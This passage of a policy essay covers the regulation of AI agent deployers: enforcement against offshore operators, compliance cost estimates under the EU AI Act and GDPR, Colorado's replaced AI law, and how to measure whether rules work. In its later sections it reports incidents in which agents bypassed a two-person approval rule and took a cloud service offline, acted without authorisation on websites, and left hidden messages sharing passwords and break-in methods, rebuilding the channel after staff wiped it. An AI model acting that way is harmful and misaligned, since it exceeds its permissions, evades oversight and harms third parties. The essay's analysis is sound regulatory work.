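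Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. A rule should require platforms that receive a credible complaint to suspend the agent and preserve its records, because deleting the account also deletes the evidence of who ran it.

### When the deployer is abroad

If the operator had been traced to another country, the regulator would have had to deliver legal papers there. Under the Hague Service Convention of 1965, a regulator sends the papers to an authority in the other country, which delivers them. This can take months, and the convention does not apply when the address is unknown. American courts can allow other methods, including email.

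Once an offshore operator has been served with court papers, a court can give judgment against it but usually can't collect the money. Courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's fines. They are more willing to enforce an award that compensates a victim, though British law bars British courts from enforcing foreign awards that multiply the compensation. A drafter who wants judgments to be enforced abroad should therefore provide for compensation as well as penalties, and keep the two separate.

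A fine from a foreign regulator can achieve little on its own, as one data protection case shows. In October 2022 France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France. The company did not show that it had complied, so in 2023 the authority added €5.2 million, which was as hard to collect as the first fine.

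The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems, but not foreign deployers, to appoint a representative in the EU. A drafter could extend this duty to foreign businesses whose AI agents contact residents. A representative would give the regulator somebody to write to, though fraudsters would not appoint one.

Freezing a deployer's assets works if some of them are in the country, such as a balance held with a payment company. The court has to act before the deployer hears of the case and moves the money. Courts can order a short freeze without hearing from the deployer, and then hold a hearing.

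Blocking payments can work even when the deployer has no assets in the country. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods from shops advertised in spam emails. They found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software advertised in the spam. The spammers had many computers and web addresses, but few banks would take their business.

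Suppose a foreign firm's AI agents collect €2,000 a day from residents for debts that do not exist. If serving papers takes four months, the firm collects about €240,000 before the case begins. If the regulator can order payment companies to stop within three days, the firm collects €6,000. (These figures are invented.) The firm can open new accounts, so the order should cover whoever controls it as well as its current name. A payment block does not work against operators who are not trying to earn money, such as the matplotlib operator.

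Police can also cooperate across borders when the losses are large enough. Altwlkany and colleagues describe a 2024 operation in which Korean and Chinese authorities arrested 27 people and broke up a phone fraud ring that had taken about $1.1 billion from more than 1,900 victims. Foreign police will not do the same for a smaller harm, such as an attack on someone's reputation.

The most useful precedent for reaching offshore deployers is the car-warranty case. Cox and Jones had worked through companies in Panama and Hungary, but the FCC could stop their calls without help from either country by giving orders to American phone companies, which had strong reasons to obey.

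### Where the comparison with phone calls fails

Every phone call carries a number, even if a false one, and enters the network through some phone company, but agents have no numbering system. An agent's email or web request is mixed in with everyone else's, and the internet address it comes from may belong to a home router, a rented server or a service that hides its customers.

When the whole agent runs on a private machine, enforcers also have no equivalent of striking off a phone company. OpenClaw, as Shambaugh points out, is free software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Some of the models people use with it are free to download, so an operator may have no account for a model company to close.

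Agents are also harder to group by deployer. Prasad and colleagues could link millions of calls because the calls in each campaign played the same recording. An agent can write a different message to every recipient, so 10,000 victims may not realise they are complaining about the same deployer.

Agents are easier to police than phone calls in one respect. A phone company signs a call without knowing what the caller will say, whereas a company that serves a model can usually see what the agent is doing. There are also far fewer large model companies than phone companies, of which more than 9,000 had filed with the FCC by September 2025. If an agent depends on a large model company, a traceback could be quick.

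A rule for agents should therefore require the companies that agents have to use to trace agents and cut them off: those that serve models, host agents, process payments and run large platforms. They would have to answer a tracing request within 24 hours, suspend an agent on the regulator's order and preserve its records. Deployers should be able to appeal quickly, since a mistaken order could close an honest business. The regulator should publish how much it fines, how much it collects, and how long each harmful agent ran before somebody stopped it.

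Such a rule would have applied to the matplotlib agent through GitHub and the model companies. It would have little effect on an agent that runs a downloaded model on a home computer and only sends emails. The email company may be the only business that can stop that agent.

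## Estimating compliance costs and their effect on competition

Some of a deployer's costs of complying with a law on agents are fixed, meaning they stay the same however much the firm uses its agents. Writing a risk policy, taking legal advice and setting up logs are mostly fixed costs. Other costs are variable, meaning they grow with use, such as the cost of having a clerk approve every payment.

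Fixed costs are a greater burden on small firms. Suppose a compliance programme costs €150,000 (an invented figure). That is 15% of turnover for a firm with €1 million a year, and 0.015% for a firm with €1 billion. If the small firm's agent makes 4,800 payments a year and the large firm's makes 4.8 million, the programme adds about €31 per payment for the small firm and 3 cents for the large one. By contrast, having a clerk check a payment for three minutes, at €40 an hour, costs either firm €2.

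A rule with high fixed costs can raise every firm's costs and still help the largest firms if it drives out their smaller rivals. Requirements for licences and written risk programmes are examples. The cost of sign-off depends more on how many actions need approval.

### The estimates for the EU's AI Act

Most of the cost figures in the debate on the AI Act come from one study. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote it for the Commission with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* (2021) reports the study's best-known result, that compliance would cost 17% of total AI investment.

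The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, soon published a far more alarming estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller 2021) put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. In reply, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) suggested that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by all expected AI investment. But the Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study took to be 10% of the total. The 17% also applies to a firm that doesn't already meet any of the requirements, whereas most firms would check their systems' accuracy anyway.

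The first correction alone reduces €31 billion to €3.1 billion, or about €620 million a year, which is close to the top of the Commission's range. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (European Commission, 2025) restates the 2021 estimate as at most €100 million to €500 million a year for providers, plus about €100 million for verification. The €31 billion figure was still in use in March 2026, when it appeared in the title of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE.

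The two think tanks also disagreed about the cost to a small firm. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put it at up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm that "deploys" a high-risk system. CEPS traced this figure to its own estimate for a quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company controls its products. Setting one up from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. The Act requires only providers to have such a system, so the figure doesn't apply to deployers.

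Mueller's case is stronger for small providers. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff defended leaving the cost of a quality system out of their assessment because most companies that make AI systems already have one, but a start-up selling its first agent may well lack one.

He also pointed out that the total depends on how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15%. Its 2026 draft guidelines could make the share much higher for agents, because they would treat an agent as high-risk if its seller advertises it for almost any purpose.

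The main estimate for deployers is much smaller and has attracted less attention. The Commission estimated in the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal that human oversight would cost a firm using a high-risk system roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €40 an hour, that pays for 125 to 200 hours a year, or 30 to 48 minutes per working day.

Whether this is realistic depends on how the deployer runs the agent. The invoice firm would spend 240 hours a year (€9,600) approving all its payments, or 30 hours (€1,200) approving only the large ones. The debt-collection firm, whose agents send 100,000 messages a day, would exceed the estimate on the first day if someone had to approve each message.

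### The savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, its staff estimated that the changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year.

| Proposed change | Who saves | Saving per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| End firms' duty to ensure AI literacy | Providers and deployers | €222.75 million | 222,750 firms save €1,000 each |
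| Delay the high-risk rules until standards are ready | Providers | €68 million to €204 million | Costs would be 34% higher without standards |
| Move oversight of some systems to the EU's AI Office | National authorities | €3.7 million | 62 fewer posts |
| Simplify documents for firms slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized | Providers | €2.5 million | 1,250 firms save €2,000 each |
| Stop registering systems exempted from the high-risk class | Providers | €148,500 | 1,485 firms save €100 each |

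Only the first row concerns deployers, and it makes up at least half of the total. It depends on the €1,000 average, which is a guess. In a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pact on AI, 36% expected the literacy duty to cost them up to €10,000 a year. The staff chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented and many firms train their employees anyway. If the true average were €200, the saving would be about €45 million. The final law also kept a softer version of the duty, so firms will probably save less than estimated in the proposal.

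The 34% in the second row is no more reliable, because it comes from the same survey, in which four in ten respondents could not give a figure. A delay also mostly postpones compliance costs rather than removing them. The staff did not estimate how much the delay saves deployers.

Eunews (2025) attributed savings of at least €225 million a year to simpler documentation, but documentation accounts for €2.5 million in the staff's table. Adding the literacy saving to that €2.5 million gives almost exactly €225 million.

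The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission counted savings but not costs. If providers stop registering exempted systems, each saves about €100, but authorities may spend more on finding those systems. Firms that had already prepared for the original deadline may have to pay again to adapt. A drafter comparing two versions of a deployer's duty would need to estimate each version's cost to firms, its cost to the regulator, and the harm it prevents.

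### What economists measured after earlier rules

Nobody can yet measure the cost of the AI Act's high-risk duties, since they don't apply until December 2027. The closest evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Like Article 26 of the AI Act, the GDPR binds organisations that rely on other companies' technology.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. In the week after it took effect, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from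 vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels overall, but the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. The study suggests that a duty on the users of a technology can change who sells it, at least for some months. Paperwork may not have been the cause, because the law also aimed to make websites share less data, and dropping a vendor is one way to do that.

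*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, found larger effects. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, it estimated that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because the law affected the whole store at once, it is hard to find a comparison group, and other changes in the store could account for part of the drop. The study also used a model to estimate that consumers would lose about a third of the value they get from apps in the long run, not counting what they gained in privacy.

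Evidence on how licences might affect the number of deployers comes from human occupations, which have a long record of licensing. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung, in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), compared American workers near state borders where only one of the two states licensed an occupation. They estimated that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average. These licences often require months of training, which a licence to run an agent might not, and the study did not test whether licensed workers did a better job. Still, the estimate suggests that a licence covering ordinary uses of agents would keep out a noticeable share of deployers, including some careful ones.

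### How Colorado gave up its 2024 act

Colorado changed its duties on AI deployers because of their expected cost, before the duties took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act in May 2024 but objected that it created a "complex compliance regime". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), he soon formed a working group to propose revisions. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 in a special session in August 2025.

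The state was also a deployer. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) records that the courts asked for seven full-time posts to bring the software that scores people on probation into line with the act, and that the budget committee gave them half a post. State agencies also disagreed about which of their systems the act covered. The courts' estimate was 14 times what their funder thought necessary, so a legislature should be wary of cost claims from deployers or their funders.

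The AI company xAI then sued in federal court to stop the act. The attorney general joined xAI in a motion to delay enforcement, and the court ordered him not to investigate violations or enforce the act until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) dates the order to 27 April. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. On 14 May Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, and the 2024 act never took effect.

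The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, along with the risk programmes and impact assessments. Deployers no longer have to report to the attorney general any discrimination they discover. They must still tell people before using the software on them, and explain an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

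The new law is broader in other ways. Goodwin notes that it covers banks and credit unions, which the 2024 act exempted. It also applies when the software is more than a trivial factor in a decision, whereas the 2024 act required it to be a "substantial factor".

The dropped duties mostly imposed fixed costs. The cost of the remaining duties grows with the number of people a deployer turns down, since an employer must send an explanation to each applicant it rejects. This change is easier on small firms in principle, but the 2024 act had already exempted most small employers from its costliest duties, so the relief went mainly to larger ones.

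Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who wrote the original act, supported the change and called the first version "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the sponsors argued that people who lose a job or a home deserve to know why, and that a law could promise this without being "onerous" for business.

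SB26-189 drew unusual alliances. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association among the supporters at a Senate hearing. The state's Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and a communications workers' union wanted amendments.

The main argument against the repeal is that individual explanations don't reveal patterns of discrimination. A woman who learns why an employer's software rejected her cannot see from this that it rejects women twice as often as men. Finding that out takes testing, which the new law no longer requires the deployer to do. Goodwin expects many firms to test anyway, because they remain liable for discrimination and can no longer pass that liability on by contract. This seems likely for companies with lawyers, but less likely for a firm with 60 employees that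 has never faced a discrimination claim.

### Does licensing entrench large AI firms?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Critics replied that a large company was asking for protection from its competitors. People now make the same objection to almost any AI licence, including licences for deployers, but licensing deployers affects competition differently from licensing model companies.

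Requiring deployers to hold a licence can favour large deployers over small ones. If a licence to run debt-collection agents cost €150,000, a two-person firm with a turnover of €1.5 million would spend 10% of its turnover on it, while the cost to a bank would be negligible. This is a sound objection to licensing uses like debt collection. It is much weaker if only a few dangerous uses need a licence, such as running a town's water supply, because very small firms rarely want to do that work.

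A licence for deployers costs model companies such as OpenAI or Google nothing directly, though it may lose them customers. But deployers with duties will prefer suppliers that make those duties easy to meet. Deployers need documents, logs and test results, which a large company can provide and the volunteer who wrote a free scaffold usually cannot. The GDPR study similarly found that websites bore most of the duties while the biggest vendors gained market share. Duties on deployers could therefore entrench large AI companies even without a licence.

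A licence for developing the most capable models would directly protect its holders from competition. The fee would matter little, because anyone who can train such a model can afford it. The main barriers would be delay and the chance of refusal, so the drafter should set a deadline for decisions and allow appeals.

But clear duties may help small vendors. A customer who cannot judge an agent's safety will tend to buy from a well-known company. If the law specifies what logs and approval screens an agent must have, and someone checks them, an unknown vendor can show that its product is as good. The staff paper on the Omnibus reports that many associations of small firms asked the Commission to keep the essential rules that had let them compete on equal terms. The Jacques Delors Centre says that vague rules favour big companies, which have the lawyers to exploit them.

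These are opinions, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI agents. The effect also depends on how much it costs to prove compliance. If certification costs €150,000 and the vendor earns €2,000 a year from each customer, it needs 75 new customers in the first year to cover the certificate.

If registered deployers name their suppliers, a regulator can check for entrenchment by calculating the five largest suppliers' combined share before the rule starts and every six months afterwards. A single early measurement would mislead, because most of the GDPR's effect on vendors faded within about seven months.

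### Lowering the fixed costs

Legislatures can reduce fixed costs without exempting anyone. The table takes the €150,000 programme and assumes that it consists of €60,000 for legal work, €60,000 for setting up and testing, and €30,000 in official fees. The firm has a turnover of €1 million. (All the figures and reductions are illustrations.)

| Measure | What it changes | Cost left for the firm |
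|---|---|---|
| Official templates | Halves the legal work | €120,000 |
| Safe harbour | Cuts the legal work by a third | €130,000 |
| Fees scaled to size | Cuts the fees by 90% | €123,000 |
| The seller complies once for 1,000 customers | Spreads the whole programme | €150 |

Templates are cheap to provide, but the savings are limited. The Commission's staff assumed that simplified documents under the AI Act would save 25%, or €2,000 per high-risk system. Templates can also encourage firms to fill in the blanks without thinking about their own agents.

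A safe harbour protects a firm that follows a recognised standard. Under Colorado's 2024 act, a deployer could show reasonable care by running a risk programme that followed a framework from NIST, the federal standards body. This reduced the risk of losing a case, but the programme itself was the main expense. A safe harbour lowers fixed costs only if the standard has a short version for simple uses, such as an agent that pays existing suppliers up to a fixed limit.

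Scaled fees are the easiest to administer because tax records show a firm's size. The AI Act already requires lower assessment fees for small providers. But fees are often a minor part of compliance costs, and cutting them does not reduce the staff time required.

Having the seller handle compliance saves the most money. At €150 per customer, the small firm pays 0.015% of its turnover, the same share as the firm with €1 billion in turnover. But this favours sellers who already have many customers. A new seller with 20 customers would have to charge each of them €7,500.

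To avoid that, the regulator could pay some of the fixed cost itself by publishing a log format, a set of test cases and a free approval screen that any scaffold can include. If this cost €500,000 and 10,000 firms used it, the public would spend €50 per firm, and the new vendor could start from the same software as the largest one. The regulator would also need a yearly budget for upkeep, because test cases written for one generation of models may miss the mistakes of the next.

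## Judging a rule that binds large firms while small operators evade it

Cheaper compliance will bring in some small deployers, but others will ignore the rule or never hear of it. Their noncompliance makes the rule a failure only if they cause a large share of the harm, so a legislature should estimate that share before it drops the rule or spends heavily on pursuing hobbyists.

### The arithmetic of partial coverage

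Suppose large deployers cause 80% of the harm that agents do, and duties on them halve their share. Total harm falls by 40%, even if no one else changes their behavior. Some harm may reappear if customers move to deployers who ignore the rule or firms split up to stay under a threshold. If the harm that reappears equals 10% of the original total, the total still falls by 30%.

In general, the fall in total harm is *s* × *r* − *d*. Here *s* is the share of harm that the bound deployers cause, *r* is the fraction of it that the duties prevent, and *d* is the harm that reappears elsewhere, as a share of the original total. The table changes one input at a time. (All the figures are illustrations.)

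| Case | *s* | *r* | *d* | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 50% | 10% | Falls 30% |
| Large deployers cause half as much of the harm | 40% | 50% | 10% | Falls 10% |
| The duties work half as well | 80% | 25% | 10% | Falls 10% |
| Approvals are mostly nominal | 80% | 5% | 10% | Rises 6% |
| Much more harm reappears | 80% | 50% | 40% | No change |

Because *s* and *r* are multiplied, halving either one reduces the result by the same amount. Arguments about small deployers concern *s* and *d*, but a rule that covers every large firm can still fail because *r* is low, for example if clerks at those firms approve payments without reading them.

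Extending the rule to small deployers would reduce harm less than it might seem. In the starting case, they cause the other 20% of harm. If they all complied and halved it, total harm would fall by another 10 percentage points. If the deployers who complied caused only a tenth of that harm, the drop would be one point, and probably less, since people who comply tend to be careful already.

Harm may not change in proportion to use. Suppose a tenth of all agent activity moves from deployers the rule binds to deployers it doesn't, and stays as risky as it was before the rule. Total harm then falls by 35%. If the activity becomes twice as risky when it moves, because the new deployers keep no backups, harm falls by 25%. It would have to become four and a half times as risky to cancel the rule's benefit.

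### How agent use divides

The best figures are for hosted consumer agents, which run on the seller's computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent on 8 September. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half. OpenAI's Dots is a similar product.

Counting accounts overstates how much an agent is used. Some weeks after Muse's launch, internal data showed that just over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that about a quarter of the people who had set it up used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million people, according to a Ukrainian news report, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов,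 2026).

The main figure for self-run agents covers OpenClaw, the free scaffold from the Melbourne gym case. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, cites reports that about 500,000 copies were reachable from the internet in late March 2026. The count would exclude copies set up as intended, because OpenClaw's designers meant it to run privately on the user's own device. It may also include abandoned copies.

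Three million weekly Muse users against 500,000 copies of OpenClaw would give the hosted product about 86% of the two combined. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different months and leave out every other product. It also counts people when a rule is concerned with what their agents do. If each Muse user's agent took 10 actions a week that affected outsiders, and each copy of OpenClaw took 100, Muse would account for only 37.5% of the actions. (The action counts are invented.)

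Agents that companies run on their own systems are harder to count, because a firm that connects one to its accounts usually has no duty to tell anyone. These agents may well do more than all consumer agents combined, but only registration or reports from model companies would show whether they do.

Even if a large share of agents is hosted, that helps only if the law binds the host. The EU's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so Muse's 10 million accounts would add almost nothing to the coverage of Article 26. They would count if the law made the seller of a finished consumer agent its default deployer. Meta also plans a version, which Zuckerberg called "Muse Confidential VM", that would hide users' content even from Meta. Meta could still build spending limits and approval screens into that version, but it might have no readable logs to give an inspector.

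### Who ran the agents that caused harm

Incident databases mostly don't show how much harm comes from large deployers and how much from small ones, though they should. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 failures from the two main public collections and classed 242 of them, about 35%, as high autonomy. They had to infer this from news reports because neither collection records how autonomously the agent ran, whether it had to stop for approval, or who bore the harm.

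The AI Incident Database, one of the two collections, names deployers, though sometimes only as "Unknown scammers". The OECD entry on the Melbourne gym case lists the industry, the type of harm and the groups affected, but not what kind of person or firm ran the agent.

In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, and groups 11 of them under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Judging by their titles, at least two of the 11 involve Meta's own systems, one involves an individual's OpenClaw agent that tried to delete her emails, and at least three involve alleged criminals. Atherton warns that such groups partly reflect which reports the editors were working through, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind of incident occurs.

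MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify the whole of the larger AI Incident Database, also puts more incidents under malicious actors than under any other heading. Most of those are fraud and scams, and many involve deepfakes but no agent. The tracker estimates that 26% of reported incidents would count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and 5% as prohibited. If so, more than two thirds of reported incidents involve systems for which Article 26 sets no duties.

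An 80% share for large deployers is implausible for deliberate fraud, since fraudsters run their own tools, but more plausible for accidents. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug in December 2025. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports further unauthorised activity by agents that OpenAI seems to have built.

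Deployers can prevent even some attacks. Some attackers hijack an honest firm's agent, and that firm can reduce the damage by limiting what the agent may do. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public disclosures about agents. Of these, 110 were attacks or attempted attacks in real use, and 92 of those caused actual harm. Another 92 were failures that no attacker had triggered, and 87 of those caused actual harm. The registry does not sort deployers by size, so *s* cannot be calculated from it.

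### One person and 14 companies

The main objection to the coverage argument is that one small operator can do enormous damage. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, June 2026) describes a young man with little experience who used coding agents to access data from at least 14 companies. He also tried and failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. His instructions were vague and full of typing errors, and the agents did nearly all the technical work.

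Researchers learned by luck about a man who had taken over someone else's server. The server's owner contacted a security research group, which obtained the man's full history of prompts to an AI agent. The prompts included his name because he had asked the same agent to edit his CV.

Bigger cases followed. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) covers a September report by the company Gambit Security. In October, Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reported that one person had allegedly breached the websites of more than 100 companies for an estimated $5,000, or less than $50 each.

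None of the duties on deployers would have stopped the amateur, who was already breaking the law and was very unlikely to register. But he depended on agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and either company could have cut him off if it had noticed. His case is therefore a good argument for duties on the large companies that supply small operators, and a weaker one for extending registration or sign-off to everyone. Suppliers cannot cut off an attacker who runs both the scaffold and the model on his own machine.

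The problem will probably grow as small operators gain abilities that only large laboratories have now. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes how OpenAI's agents left messages for one another inside the company's systems, sharing passwords and ways of breaking in, before they broke into Hugging Face. Staff accidentally wiped the messages, but the agents had a new channel within two days. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher, expects attackers to set up such groups of agents on purpose.

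### Where averages mislead

An average is a fair guide when harm consists of many small, separate events, such as misdirected payments, wrong bookings or unfair rejections of job applicants. A regulator can see thousands of them each year, and no single one changes the total much.

It is a poor guide when a few events make up most of the harm. Suppose agents cause €100 million of ordinary harm a year, €80 million of it through large deployers. Suppose also that about once in 20 years a small operator causes €4 billion of damage, which averages €200 million a year. The true yearly average is then €300 million, and large deployers cause only 27% of it. A rule that halves their share cuts total harm by 13%, where the ordinary figures promised 40%. (These figures are invented.)

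The mistake would probably not show up in the data. If such an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 77% chance that none happens in the first five years. A reviewer would then find, correctly, that large deployers had caused 80% of recorded harm. The counting method can also hide the mistake. Kumar and colleagues count a whole campaign as one record however many victims it has, so the theft of 600,000 card records could count the same as one deleted database.

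A drafter should judge duties by the worst plausible case when they are meant to prevent harms such as break-ins at many companies at once, mass theft of personal data, or interference with water or power supplies. That supports licences for the few dangerous uses, and duties on model companies and hosts to look for misuse by any customer.

Total harm can also fall while harm to some people rises. In the starting case, total harm falls by 30%, but harm from deployers the rule does not bind rises by half, from 20% to 30% of the original total. The people they harm are also the least likely to find anyone who can pay compensation.

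### How data protection authorities spread their fines

The GDPR is a test of whether punishing the largest firms changes everybody's behaviour. By January 2025, the law firm DLA Piper had counted €5.88 billion in GDPR fines. The ten largest, all on Meta, Amazon, TikTok, LinkedIn and Uber, total about €4.4 billion, three quarters of that sum.

Most of the decisions concern smaller cases. CMS, another law firm, had found more than 2,000 published fines by spring 2024. Spain's authority has issued the most, many of them for a few thousand euros or less, and some to individuals whose cameras filmed the street. France's data protection authority issued 87 sanctions in 2024, worth about €55 million, including 69 under a simplified procedure that caps fines at €20,000. Those 69 could have brought in at most €1.4 million, or 2.5% of the total. Most of the rest came from a €50 million fine on the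 telecoms company Orange, imposed under related rules for its advertising.

Large fines change the companies that receive them. In January 2022 the French authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook under French cookie rules, because both had made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Google added a button to reject them all, first in France and then elsewhere in Europe. This one company's change reached a very large number of people. Under the coverage argument, a duty on the seller of a consumer agent should work the same way.

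There is less evidence that other firms learn from such fines. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million, partly because its users had not validly consented to personalised advertising. About a year later, Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements the researchers drew from EU law. The figure might have been even lower without the fine, and many of the sites may have doubted that a French decision applied to them.

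All 680 sites used pop-ups from five vendors, so regulators could have improved most of the sites by making those vendors change their default settings. Makers of popular scaffolds and hosted agents are in a similar position to the vendors. A legislature that relies on a few large fines to set an example should expect the fined firms to change and most others to wait, unless their suppliers change the product for them.

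### What to measure after the rule starts

A reviewer needs figures from before the rule starts, so the regulator should begin collecting them at least a year ahead.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity covered | Ask model companies, hosts and payment companies for totals of actions affecting outsiders, and compare them with the bound deployers' logs | Most users are covered but most actions are not |
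| Displacement | Compare growth in uncovered activity with growth in a similar country that has no such rule | Uncovered activity jumps just after the start |
| Incidents by type of operator | Sort them into large firm, small firm, individual, criminal and unknown, and divide by each group's activity | The "unknown" group grows, or unbound agents become riskier |
| Worst single harm | Record the largest loss from each type of operator | One small operator's incident exceeds a year of ordinary harm |
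| Penalties collected | Divide money paid by money ordered, separately for large and small deployers | Small deployers hardly ever pay |

Counting incidents without counting activity can mislead. Suppose that before the rule large deployers had 80 incidents in 800 million actions, and unbound ones had 20 in 200 million. A year later large deployers have 45 in 750 million, and unbound ones have 40 in 250 million. The total has fallen from 100 to 85, so the rule seems to be working. But the rate among unbound deployers has risen from one incident per 10 million actions to 1.6, which suggests that the riskier users were the ones who moved. (The figures are invented.)

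A rule that makes large deployers report incidents can raise their reported total even when their agents do less harm. The reviewer should therefore also use records that do not depend on the deployer, such as complaints to regulators, refunds by banks and insurance claims.

Comparing two independent lists also helps show how much harm goes unrecorded. Wang and colleagues counted incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one collection and 16 in the other, with six in both, for a total of 30 different incidents. If each collection had found its incidents independently, that overlap would imply a true total of about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6). The real number is probably higher, since well-known incidents tend to reach both lists. Repeating this comparison every year would help a reviewer tell a rise in incidents from an improvement in recording.

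Fines go uncollected for different reasons. By early 2025 Ireland had collected roughly €20 million of more than €3 billion in GDPR fines, mainly because the companies were challenging them in court. Those companies can pay if they lose, whereas many robocallers who owe fines in the United States cannot pay or cannot be found. The reviewer should report fines under appeal separately from fines that nobody expects to collect.

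The legislature should decide in advance what results would make it change the rule. For example, it could provide that if deployers not bound by the rule cause more than 40% of measured harm two years in a row, the companies that host their agents and process their payments take on new duties.
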